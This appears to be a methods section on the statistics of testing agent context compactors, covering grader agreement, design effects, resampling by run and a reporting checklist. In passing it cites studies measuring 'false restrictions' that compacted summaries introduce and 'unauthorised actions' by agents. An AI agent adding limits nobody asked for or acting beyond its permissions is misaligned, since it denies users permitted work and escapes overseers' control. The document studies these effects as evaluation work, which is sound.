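Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so high agreement doesn't prove that either is right. In Chu's study, two copies of one model agreed almost perfectly with each other but much less well with a person (κ = .38). Agreement can also be much lower on hard cases. Zhan and colleagues had a second model regrade 8,686 of their first judge's decisions, and kappa was .76. But where the first judge had disagreed with a simple text match, the two models agreed on only 41 percent of 1,781 decisions.

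### Runs, summaries and answers

Even with a perfect grader, another test of the same compactor would give a different score. The agent's runs would contain different events, the compactor could summarise the same run differently, and the agent could answer the same probe differently. Answers can vary even when a model is set to give its most probable answer. Zhan and colleagues sent each of 652 prompts twice at that setting, and the outcome changed for four of them.

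Answers from the same run tend to be right or wrong together. If a summariser puts the whole to-do list under "progress", every plan on it looks finished, and 20 probes about that list will mostly repeat one mistake. The design effect measures how much this increases the variance of a score:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of probes per run and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same run. With 50 runs, 20 probes per run and a correlation of .2, it is 1 + 19 × .2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 208 independent ones. If 61 percent were correct, the 95 percent interval would run from 54 to 68 percent. A tester who treated the answers as independent would report a narrower interval, from 58 to 64 percent.

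A correlation of .2 is plausible. In one part of Zhan and colleagues' writing test, 49 combinations of model and prompt processed the same 50 histories, and 39.1 percent of the 2,450 results were upgrades. The published interval, which allows for the shared histories, is 33.3 to 44.8 percent. If the results had been independent, the interval would have been about 37 to 41 percent, so the design effect was roughly 9 and the correlation about .16.

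The correlation can also be negative. For Gemini 3.1 Pro with one of the prompts, the interval was slightly narrower than it would have been if the results were independent, probably because every history contained the same mix of easy and hard claims. Testers should therefore estimate the design effect from their own data.

If a tester makes all five versions of a matched log from one real run, the 250 probes can show only what the compactor did with that session. The tester needs many such sets to generalise to other sessions.

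### Getting more information from a test

Adding runs usually reduces the uncertainty more than adding probes. Suppose half the answers are correct, and differences between runs account for 12 percent of the variance, differences between summaries of the same run for 8 percent, and everything else for 80 percent. With one summary per run, answers from the same run then have a correlation of .2.

| Design | Answers | Margin of error, in percentage points |
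|---|---|---|
| 50 runs, one summary each, 20 probes per summary | 1,000 | ±6.8 |
| 50 runs, one summary each, 40 probes per summary | 2,000 | ±6.5 |
| 50 runs, two summaries each, 20 different probes per summary | 2,000 | ±5.9 |
| 100 runs, one summary each, 20 probes per summary | 2,000 | ±4.8 |

A second summary of the same run is useful when new runs are expensive, and it is the only way to see how much the compactor's output varies. Chen and colleagues had each compactor write one summary per run, then had the agent continue from that summary three times. Their data therefore show how much the agent's later work varies, but not how often a second summary would have changed the result.

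The simplest way to get valid confidence intervals is to resample by run. If there are 50 runs, a program draws 50 at random, allowing repeats, and keeps every answer from each run it draws. It recalculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95 percent of the results. This works for *d*′, *c* and conditional source accuracy as well as for percentages. To compare two compactors, the program should draw the same runs for both. It should also draw all versions of a matched log together.

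Counting related summaries as independent can change a conclusion. Chu's follow-up test of false restrictions counted each summary separately and found a significant effect. Resampling whole groups of summaries that shared a model and a task template gave an interval that includes zero for the drop in confirmation requests (−3.6 to 25.0 percentage points).

Resampling can't estimate uncertainty when every result is the same, because every draw then gives the same score. Zhan and colleagues had this problem when their labels reduced unauthorised actions to 0 of 350 cases, so they calculated the interval from the 50 underlying histories, which gave 0 to 7.1 percent. Treating the 350 cases as independent would have given an upper limit of 1.1 percent.

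For processing trees, a hierarchical model is often better. It gives each run its own probabilities of detecting an event, knowing its source and guessing, and assumes that these vary around an average. The estimates for a run with few answers draw partly on data from the other runs, which makes them less extreme. The version that Karl Christoph Klauer published in 2010 also estimates how the probabilities vary together, for example whether runs with better detection also have better source memory. The software package TreeBUGS can fit it. The model requires an extra assumption about the shape of the variation, which a tester cannot check with only a few runs.

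### What goes wrong when unlike runs are pooled

Pooling short runs avoids extreme rates, but it can distort *d*′ if the runs differ. Suppose the agent has a *d*′ of 2 in every run, but leans strongly towards "performed" in half of them (*c* = −1) and towards "planned" in the rest (*c* = 1). The pooled hit rate is 73.9 percent and the pooled false-alarm rate is 26.1 percent, which give a *d*′ of 1.28 instead of 2 and no bias.

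Pooling can also make an agent appear sensitive when it is only guessing. Suppose one set of logs has 80 performed and 20 planned events, and the agent guesses "performed" 80 percent of the time. Another set has the reverse mix, and the agent guesses "performed" 20 percent of the time. Within each set *d*′ is 0, but the pooled hit rate of 68 percent and false-alarm rate of 32 percent give a *d*′ of 0.94. This is a risk with unedited logs, in which the mix of events depends on the work.

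Tree parameters have a similar problem. If half the runs have a detection probability of .9 and a source probability of .8, and the other half have .3 and .2, the average source probability is .5. A tree fitted to the pooled runs gives .65, because runs in which the agent detects more events get more weight.

Pooling results from different kinds of task can hide opposite trends. In Chen and colleagues' results, the success rate fell on search tasks and rose on programming tasks between the first and last of three compaction points. The combined rates were 59, 59 and 63 percent, which looks like almost no change. A tester should first calculate scores for each kind of task and pool only runs that look alike.

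### The minimum to report

A report on a compactor should contain at least:

- the full table of answers by true class, including invalid answers, with the number of runs, summaries per run and probes per summary
- the answers to lures, with recombined lures in a separate row
- retention for each class, meaning the share of events whose content is still in the compacted text
- conditional source accuracy for each class and its average over the classes
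- bias for each pair of classes, alongside *d*′ or the tree's estimates
- the same scores for the full-history and no-history controls
- 95 percent intervals from resampling by run, with a statement of which sources of chance they cover
- for free text, the grader's agreement with people in each class, and whether the scores are raw or corrected
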